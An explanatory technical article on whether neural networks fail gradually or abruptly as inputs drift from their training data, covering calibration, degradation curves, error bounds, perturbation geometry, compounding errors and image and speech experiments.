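# How neural networks fail as inputs move away from their training data: gradually or abruptly

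## What gradual and abrupt failure mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them example by example until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The trained network usually works well on inputs that resemble those examples, but in use it also receives inputs that differ from them, for instance after dust settles on a camera lens or a hospital buys a new scanner. Anyone who relies on the network needs to know how its performance changes as inputs become less like the training examples. Performance may decline gradually as the difference grows, or hold steady and then collapse, and either can happen with or without warning.

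The running example is an image classifier given increasingly noisy photographs. It assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list that includes "toucan" and "pelican". Suppose its training photographs were all sharp and well lit. The *training distribution* is the range of those photographs and how often each kind occurs. A grainy photograph taken on a dark street is an *off-distribution input*, one that is rare or absent in the training distribution. If the owner moves the camera from a studio to that street, the result is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in use and those in training.

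Researchers more often write "out-of-distribution", but Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that the term covers several different situations, so people may mistake progress on one for progress on all. The situations also differ in what can be measured. A tester can count a classifier's errors on noisy photographs of toucans, because "toucan" is still the correct label. If the classifier has no label for teapots, any label it gives a photograph of a teapot will be wrong, and the best response is to give none.

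*Severity* is how far the inputs have shifted along one chosen scale. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual scale for photographs. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions include fog, motion blur and Gaussian noise, a random speckle like the grain of a picture taken in low light. A *degradation curve* plots performance against severity.

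Suppose a classifier labels 90% of clean photographs correctly. If its accuracy at the five noise levels is 84, 77, 69, 60 and 50%, the failure is *gradual*, or graceful, because small increases in severity cause small losses. If its accuracy is instead 89, 88, 87, 30 and 20%, the failure is *abrupt*. The *break point*, the severity at which most of the performance disappears, lies between levels three and four.

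Such a curve describes random noise, and an opponent who chooses the noise can do far more damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the two cases side by side. Let f be the classifier, x a photograph, y its true label and c a corruption drawn at random from a set C. Average-case robustness is then

E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

the accuracy to expect under a typical corruption. Worst-case robustness is

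min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

the accuracy that remains under the most harmful change δ within a small size limit b. A change of this kind is a *worst-case* or *adversarial perturbation*. A degradation curve also follows one scale at a time, while a street photograph may be noisy, dark and tilted at once. When a system copes with each shift alone but not with several together, the result is a *combination failure*.

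### Accuracy, confidence and harm

An owner needs to know how fast the network's accuracy falls, whether its confidence falls as well, and how much harm its wrong outputs do. The first is easy to confuse with the other two.

*Confidence* is the probability that a network assigns to its own answer. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

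p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all labels j.

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for toucan, pelican and heron become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to one across the listed labels, so even a picture of pure static gets a label, and the formula doesn't force the confidence in that label to be low. Models that produce text can also output a confidence in words, which may not match their internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the two on degraded images.

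*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A well-calibrated classifier is right about nine in ten of the photographs it labels with 90% confidence. Testers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose noise cuts accuracy to 60%. A classifier whose confidence also drops to 60% is still calibrated, but one whose confidence stays at 90% is overconfident by 30 points, and many of its errors are *silent failures*, which are wrong outputs that come with no drop in confidence or other warning.

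Good calibration on clean inputs does not guarantee good calibration on other inputs. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested networks that find camouflaged animals in photographs. SINet-v2 had the lowest calibration error on clean images, but its error rose from 0.024 to 0.039 when the images were corrupted, while another network's rose only from 0.029 to 0.035. Measuring accuracy alone can miss such changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that under corruption, a right answer may keep much weaker support, and a model may become more confident in a wrong answer, without any change in the number of correct answers.

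A system can be good at flagging unfamiliar inputs and still classify them badly. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) reports a test on handwritten digits with added noise, which were absent from the classifiers' training data. One method, CBDL-A3, read 90.30% of the noisy digits correctly, while another, CDEC, read only 47.92% correctly. Yet CDEC's uncertainty scores were better at separating noisy digits from clean ones. The chance that a random noisy digit scored as more uncertain than a random clean one was 0.934 for CDEC and 0.788 for CBDL-A3, where 0.5 is guesswork. An office with a clerk to retype every doubtful digit might therefore prefer CDEC, but without that check more than half of its readings of noisy digits would be wrong. The test measured how well the scores picked out noisy images, which are not always misread, so it does not show directly how well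 they picked out errors.

Dymond (2021) argues in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* that the problem is not the errors themselves but how a model makes them, above all with too much confidence. This is true when someone can act on a warning that the model may be wrong. A *monitor* runs beside a system and signals when its output should not be trusted, and a *fallback* is what the system does instead, such as abstaining, handing over or stopping. Dymond's example is a drone that surveys a disaster area and, when uncertain, recommends that people catalogue that stretch by hand.

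How much harm a network's failure does depends on facts outside the network. Car makers grade a possible malfunction on how badly it could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver can control it. The grades run from A to D, the most demanding (Lohn 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*). A malfunction that threatens life in a common situation gets a D if the driver cannot control the car, but only a B if control is simple. The same misread road sign can therefore get different grades in two cars with identical cameras. Lohn adds that a car without a steering wheel has nobody to take over, so a warning from the network is much less useful.

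### One photograph and the average over many

As noise is gradually added to a photograph of a toucan, the probability a network assigns to "toucan" may fall smoothly from 95% to 51% to 49%, but the predicted label is right until another bird becomes more probable and wrong afterwards. A single input therefore usually fails abruptly, which matters to someone who depends on one picture. Accuracy over a thousand photographs can still decline gradually, because different photographs fail at different noise levels.

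After an abrupt failure, a little more noise can bring the right label back. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this kind of instability with a second test set, ImageNet-P, in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame over more than 30 frames, for example by tilting, brightening or sliding sideways one pixel at a time. Their "flip probability" is the share of neighbouring frame pairs whose labels differ (for noise, they compare each frame with the clean original instead). They found the labels surprisingly unstable, even though the frames stay close to the original picture. The measure counts changes from one wrong label to another as well as from right to wrong, so it tracks consistency, not accuracy.

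With accuracy and flip probability, each photograph is a separate case. But when a robot steers by its camera, a wrong turn affects what the camera sees next. The robot's chance of success can then shrink over a long task even if each step rarely fails, which is called *compounding error*.

### How the scale and the score change the shape

Abrupt failure is defined in terms of a "small further increase" in severity, and what counts as small depends on the scale. Suppose a classifier starts at 90% accuracy and loses half a percentage point for every unit of noise. On a linear axis, the curve is a straight line and looks gradual. A logarithmic axis gives the stretch from 1 to 10 units as much room as the stretch from 10 to 100. On that axis, the same curve looks abrupt, because accuracy falls from 89.5% to 85% over the first stretch and then to 40% over the second. Conversely, a classifier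 that loses ten points with every doubling of the noise traces a straight line on a logarithmic axis but looks abrupt on a linear one, where most of the drop is near the left edge.

This happened when Lohn covered part of each photograph with a square and plotted the results against the length of the square's side. The hidden area is the side length squared, so each equal step along the axis hides more pixels than the one before. If ten equal steps lead to a side of 150 pixels, the first step hides 225 pixels and the last hides another 4,275. We should therefore expect damage plotted on that axis to start slowly and then speed up, whatever the network does.

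Numbered severity levels have the same problem, because the jump from level three to level four may add more distortion than the jump from two to three. *SwordBench* (2026) left out the fifth and highest level of ImageNet-C because the distortion often hid the object. Some of the failures on a curve that includes such pictures occur because there is nothing left to recognise. No scale suits every purpose. For the street camera, a sensible scale would follow the conditions the camera will meet, such as the fading light over an evening.

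The score can bend a curve just as much. Imagine a network that reads ten-digit serial numbers from noisy photographs, with errors that strike each digit independently. A tester can give credit for each correct digit or only for a perfect number:

| Noise | Digits correct | Whole numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90% |
| Light | 95% | 60% |
| Medium | 90% | 35% |
| Heavy | 80% | 11% |

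The partial-credit score falls by 19 points and the pass/fail score by 79, though both are calculated from the same outputs. Image classifiers involve a milder version of this choice, between top-1 accuracy, which is how often the most probable label is the right one, and top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right label is among the five most probable. If a photograph's true label slips from first to third place, it counts as wrong under top-1 but still counts as correct under top-5.

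A score that gives partial credit can still drop abruptly. The camouflage tests in *COD10K-C* used a score that rewards partial overlap between the area a network marks and the animal's true outline. Two of the networks lost much of their score between blur levels three and four. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain that drop, but uneven spacing between the blur levels could.

A drop in accuracy also has to be read against the starting accuracy. If noise lowers one classifier's accuracy from 60% to 55% and another's from 90% to 65%, the first degrades more gracefully, but the second is still more accurate both with and without noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore report total error under corruption separately from the increase over clean error. A model that starts with low accuracy also has less accuracy to lose. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about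 videos, an obstruction like marked glass lowered accuracy by 27.1 points on the most basic questions and 14.0 on those that demand the most reasoning. The paper does not conclude from this that basic questions are more fragile, because accuracy on the harder ones started lower. One remedy is to divide the drop by the starting accuracy, as *BRUCE* (2026) does for models that answer scientific questions about images. *BRUCE* also scores the loss of calibration and the seriousness of the failures separately from the loss of accuracy.

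### From graceful networks to brittle ones

Outside machine learning, graceful degradation means that a system with broken parts keeps working as well as the remaining parts allow. Neural-network researchers of the 1980s applied the phrase to faulty inputs as well as faulty parts. They were competing with expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described such software as brittle when it met problems its builders had not foreseen. They quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had complained both about performance, because expert systems were hard to extend, and about the lack of warning, because they "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

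In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton illustrated gradual failure with a network small enough to check by hand. Four input units represent the sight of a rose and four output units represent its smell. Every unit is either +1 or −1, and each connection has a strength of +0.25 or −0.25, set so that each input contributes a quarter of every output's correct value. If one input is set to zero, each output keeps its correct sign but drops to three quarters of its full strength. Damage to the connections has a similar effect, so they wrote that performance "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage".

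The same arithmetic also produces an abrupt change. Reversing one input halves the strength of the outputs, reversing two reduces them to zero, and reversing three gives every output the wrong sign. The strength of the response declines evenly, but the signs alone give the right answer up to a point and then the wrong one.

In 1987, Waltz's *Connectionist Models* argued that systems built on logic and exact matching were "inevitably brittle", because a case even slightly outside their rules made them fail completely, whereas networks degraded gracefully on cases they had not met before. Most networks of the time were toys, and Waltz noted that they could not tell when an event was unlike anything before it, which memory systems that store past cases could do.

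Three decades later, critics called neural networks brittle too. Heaven (2019), in *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*, described an unsolved "problem of brittle AIs" and reported that some researchers hoped to fix it by adding hand-written rules, which had once been the source of brittleness. Cummings, in *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, defined brittleness as an inability to generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, such as snow-covered lane markings or a traffic sign behind a branch. That definition doesn't specify whether performance declines gradually or abruptly, so a network that gradually became useless as conditions changed would also count as brittle.

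By Lohn's definition, a brittle component works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. A component that is mediocre everywhere is therefore unreliable but not brittle. Lohn doubted that either part of the definition clearly described deep networks. Even on familiar inputs, the best image classifiers of 2020 made errors in more than 1% of uses, far too often for most safety-critical work. In Lohn's distortion tests, accuracy mostly declined gradually.

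## What mathematics predicts about the shape

In Lohn's distortion tests, accuracy over many photographs mostly declined gradually, even though the label assigned to a single photograph changes all at once. Elementary probability can explain this difference and, with some geometry, predict when accuracy will drop abruptly. Each prediction depends on assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

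### Inputs that fail at different severities

Suppose every photograph has a threshold. The classifier labels the photograph correctly at every noise severity below the threshold and wrongly at every severity above it. Accuracy at severity s is then the share of photographs whose thresholds are higher than s. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

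accuracy(s) = Φ( (μ − s) / σ ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a mean threshold of 5, the result depends heavily on σ:

| Severity | Accuracy, σ = 2 | Accuracy, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | about 100% |
| 4.5 | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 5.5 | 40% | 5% |
| 6 | 31% | about 0% |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 10% over 5.1 units of severity when the thresholds have the wide spread, and over 0.8 units when they have the narrow one. Each photograph fails abruptly in both cases, so the spread of the thresholds alone determines whether average accuracy falls gradually or abruptly.

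The drop in accuracy between two severities equals the share of thresholds between them, whether or not the thresholds follow a bell curve. The abrupt classifier described earlier, whose accuracy fell from 87% to 30% between noise levels three and four, would have 57% of its thresholds in that interval. If half the thresholds were near severity 2 and half near severity 8, accuracy would drop steeply twice, with a plateau in between, and a tester who stopped at severity 5 might conclude that accuracy had settled at 50%.

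The assumption that each photograph has a single threshold matters more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that labels can flip repeatedly, and two random draws of noise at the same severity can give one photograph two different labels. To allow for this, let a photograph with threshold T have probability Φ((T − s)/w) of a correct label, where w is the width of its transition. Average accuracy over all photographs is then Φ((μ − s)/√(σ² + w²)). With σ = 0.3 and w = 0.4, the combined width is 0.5, and accuracy falls from 98% at severity 4 to 2% at severity 6. Average accuracy therefore drops abruptly only if the thresholds lie close together and the individual transitions are sharp.

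Statisticians face the same problem when they average trajectories that each change at a different time. *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models* (2026) averages over both the timing and the sharpness of the individual changes, because a curve based on the typical timing and sharpness can differ substantially from the true average.

Summaries of a degradation curve can omit the spread entirely. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) fits an S-shaped logistic curve to accuracy and reports the severity at which accuracy falls to half its original value. Unlike the area under the curve, this measure doesn't depend on where the experimenter stops adding distortion. But both classifiers in the table reach half their accuracy at severity 5, so only the steepness of the fitted curve distinguishes them.

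Some researchers have measured thresholds directly, but for worst-case perturbations rather than noise. Verification software tries to prove that no change up to a size ε alters the network's label for a given input, and the largest ε for which this holds is that input's threshold. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) approximated these thresholds and tested whether they followed a normal distribution. The test found no significant departure from normality for 25 networks and a significant departure for nine. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues tried the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the thresholds form a bell curve. It did not fit most of their adversarially trained networks, whose training examples included worst-case perturbations. There seems to be no standard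 distribution from which to predict a curve without measuring it.

When thresholds are closely packed, the score at one severity is also more sensitive to small changes in the mean threshold. If the mean rises from 5 to 5.3, accuracy at severity 5 rises from 50% to 84% when σ is 0.3, but only to 56% when σ is 2. This might help explain the result in the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which concerns networks that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. However, large differences in the networks' mean thresholds would produce the same variance even if each network's thresholds were widely spread.

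Measured curves often have the S shape that averaging predicts. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) added noise to the inputs of small networks trained on five datasets, from cancer death rates to handwritten digits. They raised the noise in steps of 0.01 standard deviations of each input feature and estimated a 95% upper limit on the squared error at each step. A Gompertz curve, a lopsided S, fitted all five datasets closely. On the digits, with noise in every pixel, the fitted error is 2.8 times the clean error at a noise level of 0.19 and about 12 times at 0.40. On the breast cancer data, with noise in every feature, the curve climbs from the start. A good fit doesn't prove that scattered thresholds cause the shape, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and squared error changes with the network's confidence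 as well as with its labels.

### A growing share of novel inputs

Many shifts leave most inputs as they were and add some from a new source. Let λ be the share of novel inputs. Then

total error = (1 − λ) × error on familiar inputs + λ × error on novel inputs.

If a network has 2% error on familiar inputs and 60% on novel ones, its total error is 7.8% when the share of novel inputs, λ, is 0.1 and 31% when λ is 0.5. The error rises in a straight line, by 0.58 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novel inputs. This assumes that the network stays the same and that neither group of inputs gets harder as λ grows. Under those conditions, the network cannot fail abruptly as λ rises, however badly it handles novel inputs.

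The share of novel inputs can itself jump, though. A hospital that replaces every scanner over a weekend moves λ from 0 to 1, and its error rate rises from 2% to 60%. Errors can also be unevenly distributed among users. At λ = 0.1 the overall error rate is 7.8%, but novel inputs cause 77% of all mistakes, and a clinic that sends only novel scans has an error rate of 60%.

Scores that are averages over single inputs change linearly with λ, but the chance of at least one error in a batch of ten does not. If errors are independent, that chance is 18% with no novel inputs, 56% at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.5, so most of the increase comes early.

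To draw the straight line in advance, an owner must know the error on novel inputs, which usually means labelling some. Learning theorists have tried to limit that error without labels. The classic result, for problems with two labels, comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target. For every classifier in a chosen class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

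target error ≤ source error + ½D + 4√( (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ) + J.

D measures the difference between the two distributions that classifiers in the class can detect. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. ½D is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 1. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating D from m unlabelled inputs per distribution, and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. J is the smallest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the class achieves. If J is large, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

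The proof compares a trained classifier with the classifier that achieves J. The trained classifier can disagree with this reference classifier at most ½D more often on the target than on the source. Adding the reference classifier's errors on both distributions gives the bound.

The bound is too loose to predict an error curve for the mixture above. If the class is flexible enough to contain two classifiers that agree on every familiar input and disagree on every novel one, then ½D equals λ. Even if J is zero and the samples are unlimited, the bound is 2% + λ. That gives 12% at λ = 0.1, where the true error is 7.8%, and 102% at λ = 1, where the true error is 60%. The bound would be the same for a network with 6% error on novel inputs as for one with 60%, so it gives no information about how steeply error rises with λ.

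With limited data, the sampling term makes the bound much looser. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and a VC dimension of 1,601 to sort them into positive and negative. Each product type had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With 5,000 reviews and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The researchers left this term out of their calculations and acknowledged that they had far too little data for a related bound to give meaningful numbers. Their rough estimate of the distance between product types still helped rank the types as training sources, since classifiers trained on more distant types made more errors on clothing reviews.

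*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) explains why such bounds are usually loose. The bounds cover every classifier in the class, although a model's owner cares about only one, and they allow for the most damaging possible labels on the new inputs. They also reach their maximum when any classifier in the class can perfectly separate the training distribution from the new one, even if the new inputs are no harder to classify. For example, a street camera's photographs are easy to tell from studio ones because they are darker, but a toucan may be just as easy to recognise in them.

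Their alternative trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. They assume that the network's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Across 11 collections of images, one version of the resulting limit held in 99% of cases for networks whose features weren't trained to hide the difference between source and target. It missed the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four existing estimation methods came within 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated the error in 70 to 88% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the underestimates grew with the true error, so the methods were least reliable under large shifts. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightened the limit by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing on inputs that could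 have come from either distribution.

Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, two problems can have identical training data and still require different answers on new inputs. Training proceeds the same way on both, so if the correct answers on new inputs are opposite, a network that gets 10% of them wrong in one problem gets 90% wrong in the other. A theory could instead assume that the rule connecting inputs to labels changes only a little, but *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the existing definition of such a change fails when the training and new distributions cover different inputs, as they do when the new inputs are truly novel.

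A bound can also stop applying at a definite point while the network's error is still rising slowly. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang, 2026) describes an earlier bound that is valid only while the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far two distributions differ, stays below a threshold.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

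So far severity has been a single number. A photograph can change by the same amount in many directions, and some do far more damage than others. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of d = 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A linear classifier with two labels computes a score w·x + b and answers "toucan" if the score is positive and "pelican" if it is negative. The boundary between the answers is flat, and the photograph's distance from it is

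r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The worst-case perturbation runs along w, directly toward the boundary, and has length r. A change in a random direction, at an angle θ to w, must have length r/|cos θ| to reach the boundary. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w. The squares of its d components add up to one, so each squared component averages 1/d, and |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d. A random change must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to flip the answer, or 388 times for this photograph. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since half of all random directions require a change more than 575 times as long as the worst-case one.

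Suppose brightness values run from 0 to 255 and r is 40. The worst-case perturbation changes a typical value by 0.1, which is too little to see. Random noise typically has to change each value by about 40 to reach the boundary, which is enough to look like heavy grain.

The same classifier can also fail gradually on a photograph under random noise and abruptly under worst-case changes. If the noise in each value has standard deviation s, the probability that the photograph keeps its label is Φ(r/s). With r = 40, this probability is 98% at s = 20, 84% at s = 40 and 69% at s = 80. It falls towards 50% as the noise grows, because noise pushes the score up as often as down. Under the worst-case perturbation, the label stays the same for any change shorter than 40 and flips at 40.

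Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied cases between the two extremes by picking m directions at random and finding the most damaging combination of them. For a linear classifier, the length needed to change the label is about √(d/m) times r, the worst-case length. If m is 1% of d, the change is only ten times as long as the worst case, or about one brightness level per value in the example. To illustrate, they hid faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph. The picture looked unchanged, but the classifier labelled it a pineapple.

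Real networks have curved boundaries, and a boundary that bends towards the photograph may meet a random change much sooner. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point they find the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, and the curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball. A flat boundary has κ = 0. If the boundaries with nearby labels satisfy

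κ × r ≤ 0.2 × m/d

(with r measured to each boundary, and omitting a correction factor close to 1 when m is large), then the necessary length is still, with high probability, roughly 0.875 to 1.45 times √(d/m) × r.

The condition requires the ball's radius to be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary when m is 1% of d, and more than 750,000 times that distance for a single random direction in a 224 × 224 photograph. Fawzi and colleagues could not compute κ for real networks, so they examined two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. These looked nearly flat except where several labels met, and in one case they were flat enough to meet the condition with m at 0.1% of d. Ordinary noise is described by a single random direction, which requires a much flatter boundary than this result shows.

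Their direct measurements are more persuasive. For each of four trained image classifiers, they compared the measured length with √(d/m) × r on 1,000 images. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as m fell from d/4 to d/100. The formula works well in that range, even though its proof assumes a condition that nobody has fully checked.

Fog, blur and a dirty lens fit neither extreme, because the changes they cause have a structure. If that structure happens to line up with w, the network may fail at a severity where random noise of equal size would have no effect. Geometry cannot determine how often this happens, so experimenters have to measure it for natural changes, as they do for attacks that deliberately search for the smallest change that causes failure.

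### Chains of steps

Many systems must get a whole series of steps right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, success over H steps has probability p^H. This is the arithmetic behind the ten-digit serial numbers that a network reads digit by digit. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find the length that a system completes with probability q:

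H = ln(q) / ln(p).

For q = 0.5, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step when errors are rare.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

Sinha and colleagues used the formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks that a language model completes. Under distribution shift, the same sensitivity can make a gradual decline in step accuracy appear as an abrupt failure of the whole task. If a shift lowers step accuracy from 99.9% to 95%, a test of single steps shows a loss of only 4.9 points, but success on 100-step tasks falls from 90% to less than 1%.

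The success rate p^H has no break point when plotted against the number of steps H instead. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing every step halves every 69 steps from the start. As with noise, the same curve can look abrupt when the number of steps is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

The formula assumes that a system never repairs an error. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, a step accuracy of 99% is effectively 99.9%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose half the tasks have a step accuracy of 99.9% and half 98%. Success over 693 steps is then about 25%, almost all of it on the easier tasks. Using the average step accuracy of 98.95% for every task would predict less than 0.1%. Variation between tasks spreads the decline in success over a wider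 range of lengths, just as a wide spread of thresholds makes the decline more gradual for photographs.

Errors that become more frequent as the task goes on have the opposite effect. If the error rate per step starts near zero and rises evenly to about 2% at step 69, half the tasks still reach that step without an error. At half that length, success is 84%, compared with 71% under a constant error rate. At twice that length, it is 6%, compared with 25%. Success stays high for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to abrupt failure. Sinha and colleagues found that the step accuracy of language models does fall during long tasks, so p^H with a fixed p describes their failures poorly.

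## Experiments that distort images and speech step by step

To measure a degradation curve, an experimenter distorts labeled test items by the same amount, records the network's accuracy, and repeats the test with more distortion. This is the most direct way to see whether a network fails gradually or abruptly, because the experimenter sets every step. Two studies that used this method reached nearly opposite conclusions. Lohn concluded that accuracy declines only gradually as inputs move away from the training distribution. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, found that a network could lose much of its accuracy with slightly more noise.

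### Gradual decline on photographs and speech

Lohn applied ten distortions, at ten levels each, to 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and tested five standard image classifiers on them without retraining. The distortions were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, and hiding part of the picture with either one large patch or many small ones. The strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 150 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Lohn chose the ranges so that a person could usually still recognize the pictures at the strongest level.

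Most of the 50 curves can fairly be called gradual, but their shapes varied. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off far above chance. Some other distortions caused drops that Lohn called "more sudden". All five networks lost more accuracy to many scattered patches than to one large patch that hid the same share of the picture. The ranking of the networks also changed with the distortion. VGG-16 and VGG-19 held up comparatively well when pictures became darker or brighter, while Inception and Xception held up better against noise.

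For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a network that transcribes recordings. The score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reading | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |
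| Simulated background noise | 42.6% | 31.3% |

Lohn concluded that the network's performance declined gradually and about as much as people's. Calling the declines similar in size is generous, because the network's error rate quadruples between clean reading and real background noise, while people's only doubles. The figures also can't show whether the decline was gradual, because they come from separate collections of recordings rather than one collection at increasing levels of distortion. Lohn noted that Deep Speech 2 may have trained on similar accents and noise, in which case some of these recordings were not off-distribution.

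### A steep drop on noisy digits

Li and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added Gaussian noise in ten steps, each raising the standard deviation by 0.08 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained the networks only on clean digits and digits at noise level 1. For each training method, they trained 20 versions with different settings and random starting weights, picked the three most accurate at level 4, and tested those three at levels 5 and 6.

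| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, standard training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

The small network has about 370,000 weights and ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Mixup trains a network on blends of examples. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

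ResNet-50 with standard training comes closest to abrupt failure. It is almost perfect at level 4 and loses about half of its advantage over guessing within the next two levels. The small network loses three quarters of its advantage in the same two levels, but it already misclassifies more than a fifth of the digits at level 4. The steepness also depends on the combination of network and training method. Mixup softened the drop for the small network but worsened it for ResNet-50.

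Li and colleagues also found that the networks that did best under mild noise often did much worse than others under strong noise. The same happened with small colour photographs that became darker and grainier together. Someone who compares networks at only one severity could therefore choose one that does poorly at another.

They argue that standard training favours the features that best predict the label, whether or not those features survive noise. In the digits, these were small, local details. Noise destroys such details early, and accuracy collapses once they stop predicting the digit. The researchers made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced two networks. The network with standard training relied on small details. The other, trained with a method called CAD, relied more on the digit's overall structure and did best at the highest noise level. This fits the results, but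 heat maps of a few digits from two networks can't show that reliance on details caused the drop in accuracy.

Large-scale training did not remove the problem. CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained on a very large collection of captioned images, is unusually robust to many other shifts. Li and colleagues kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only a final layer to recognise clean digits. On clean digits, this classifier matched networks trained from scratch, but at the first noise level the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 percentage points behind them.

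On rotated images, by contrast, CLIP was only slightly worse at small and moderate angles than networks trained from scratch, and much better at large angles. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training images included many rotated objects but little Gaussian noise. In a test on 15 kinds of birds, CLIP lost more accuracy to noise and low resolution than networks that had first trained on ImageNet. The bird photographs came from ImageNet, however, which gave those networks an advantage.

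### How both results can hold

Different step sizes explain a little of the disagreement. On Lohn's brightness scale, each of Li and colleagues' steps adds about 20 units of noise. If Lohn's ten levels are evenly spaced, each adds 15, so a drop over two of Li and colleagues' levels would be spread over nearly three of Lohn's. Whether the increase is "slight" is also debatable, because from level 4 to level 6 the standard deviation of the noise rises by half and its power (the standard deviation squared) more than doubles.

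The images probably matter more. Average accuracy drops abruptly only when most images fail at similar severities. MNIST digits are all small, plain and alike, so they may well fail at similar noise levels. ImageNet photographs vary widely. In Lohn's example, a dog that fills the frame remains partly visible behind a patch that would completely hide a smaller dog. Neither study measured the severity at which each image failed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

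The studies also differed in how they trained and selected networks. Lohn's networks had seen rotated, rescaled and recoloured photographs during training, while Li and colleagues deliberately left these variations out. Lohn used well-known networks as they were, while Li and colleagues chose the versions that did best at level 4 and measured the drop from there. This can exaggerate the drop, because a version that excels at level 4 may not excel at level 5. They report that drops can be larger among these versions than among versions chosen for accuracy at the worst level.

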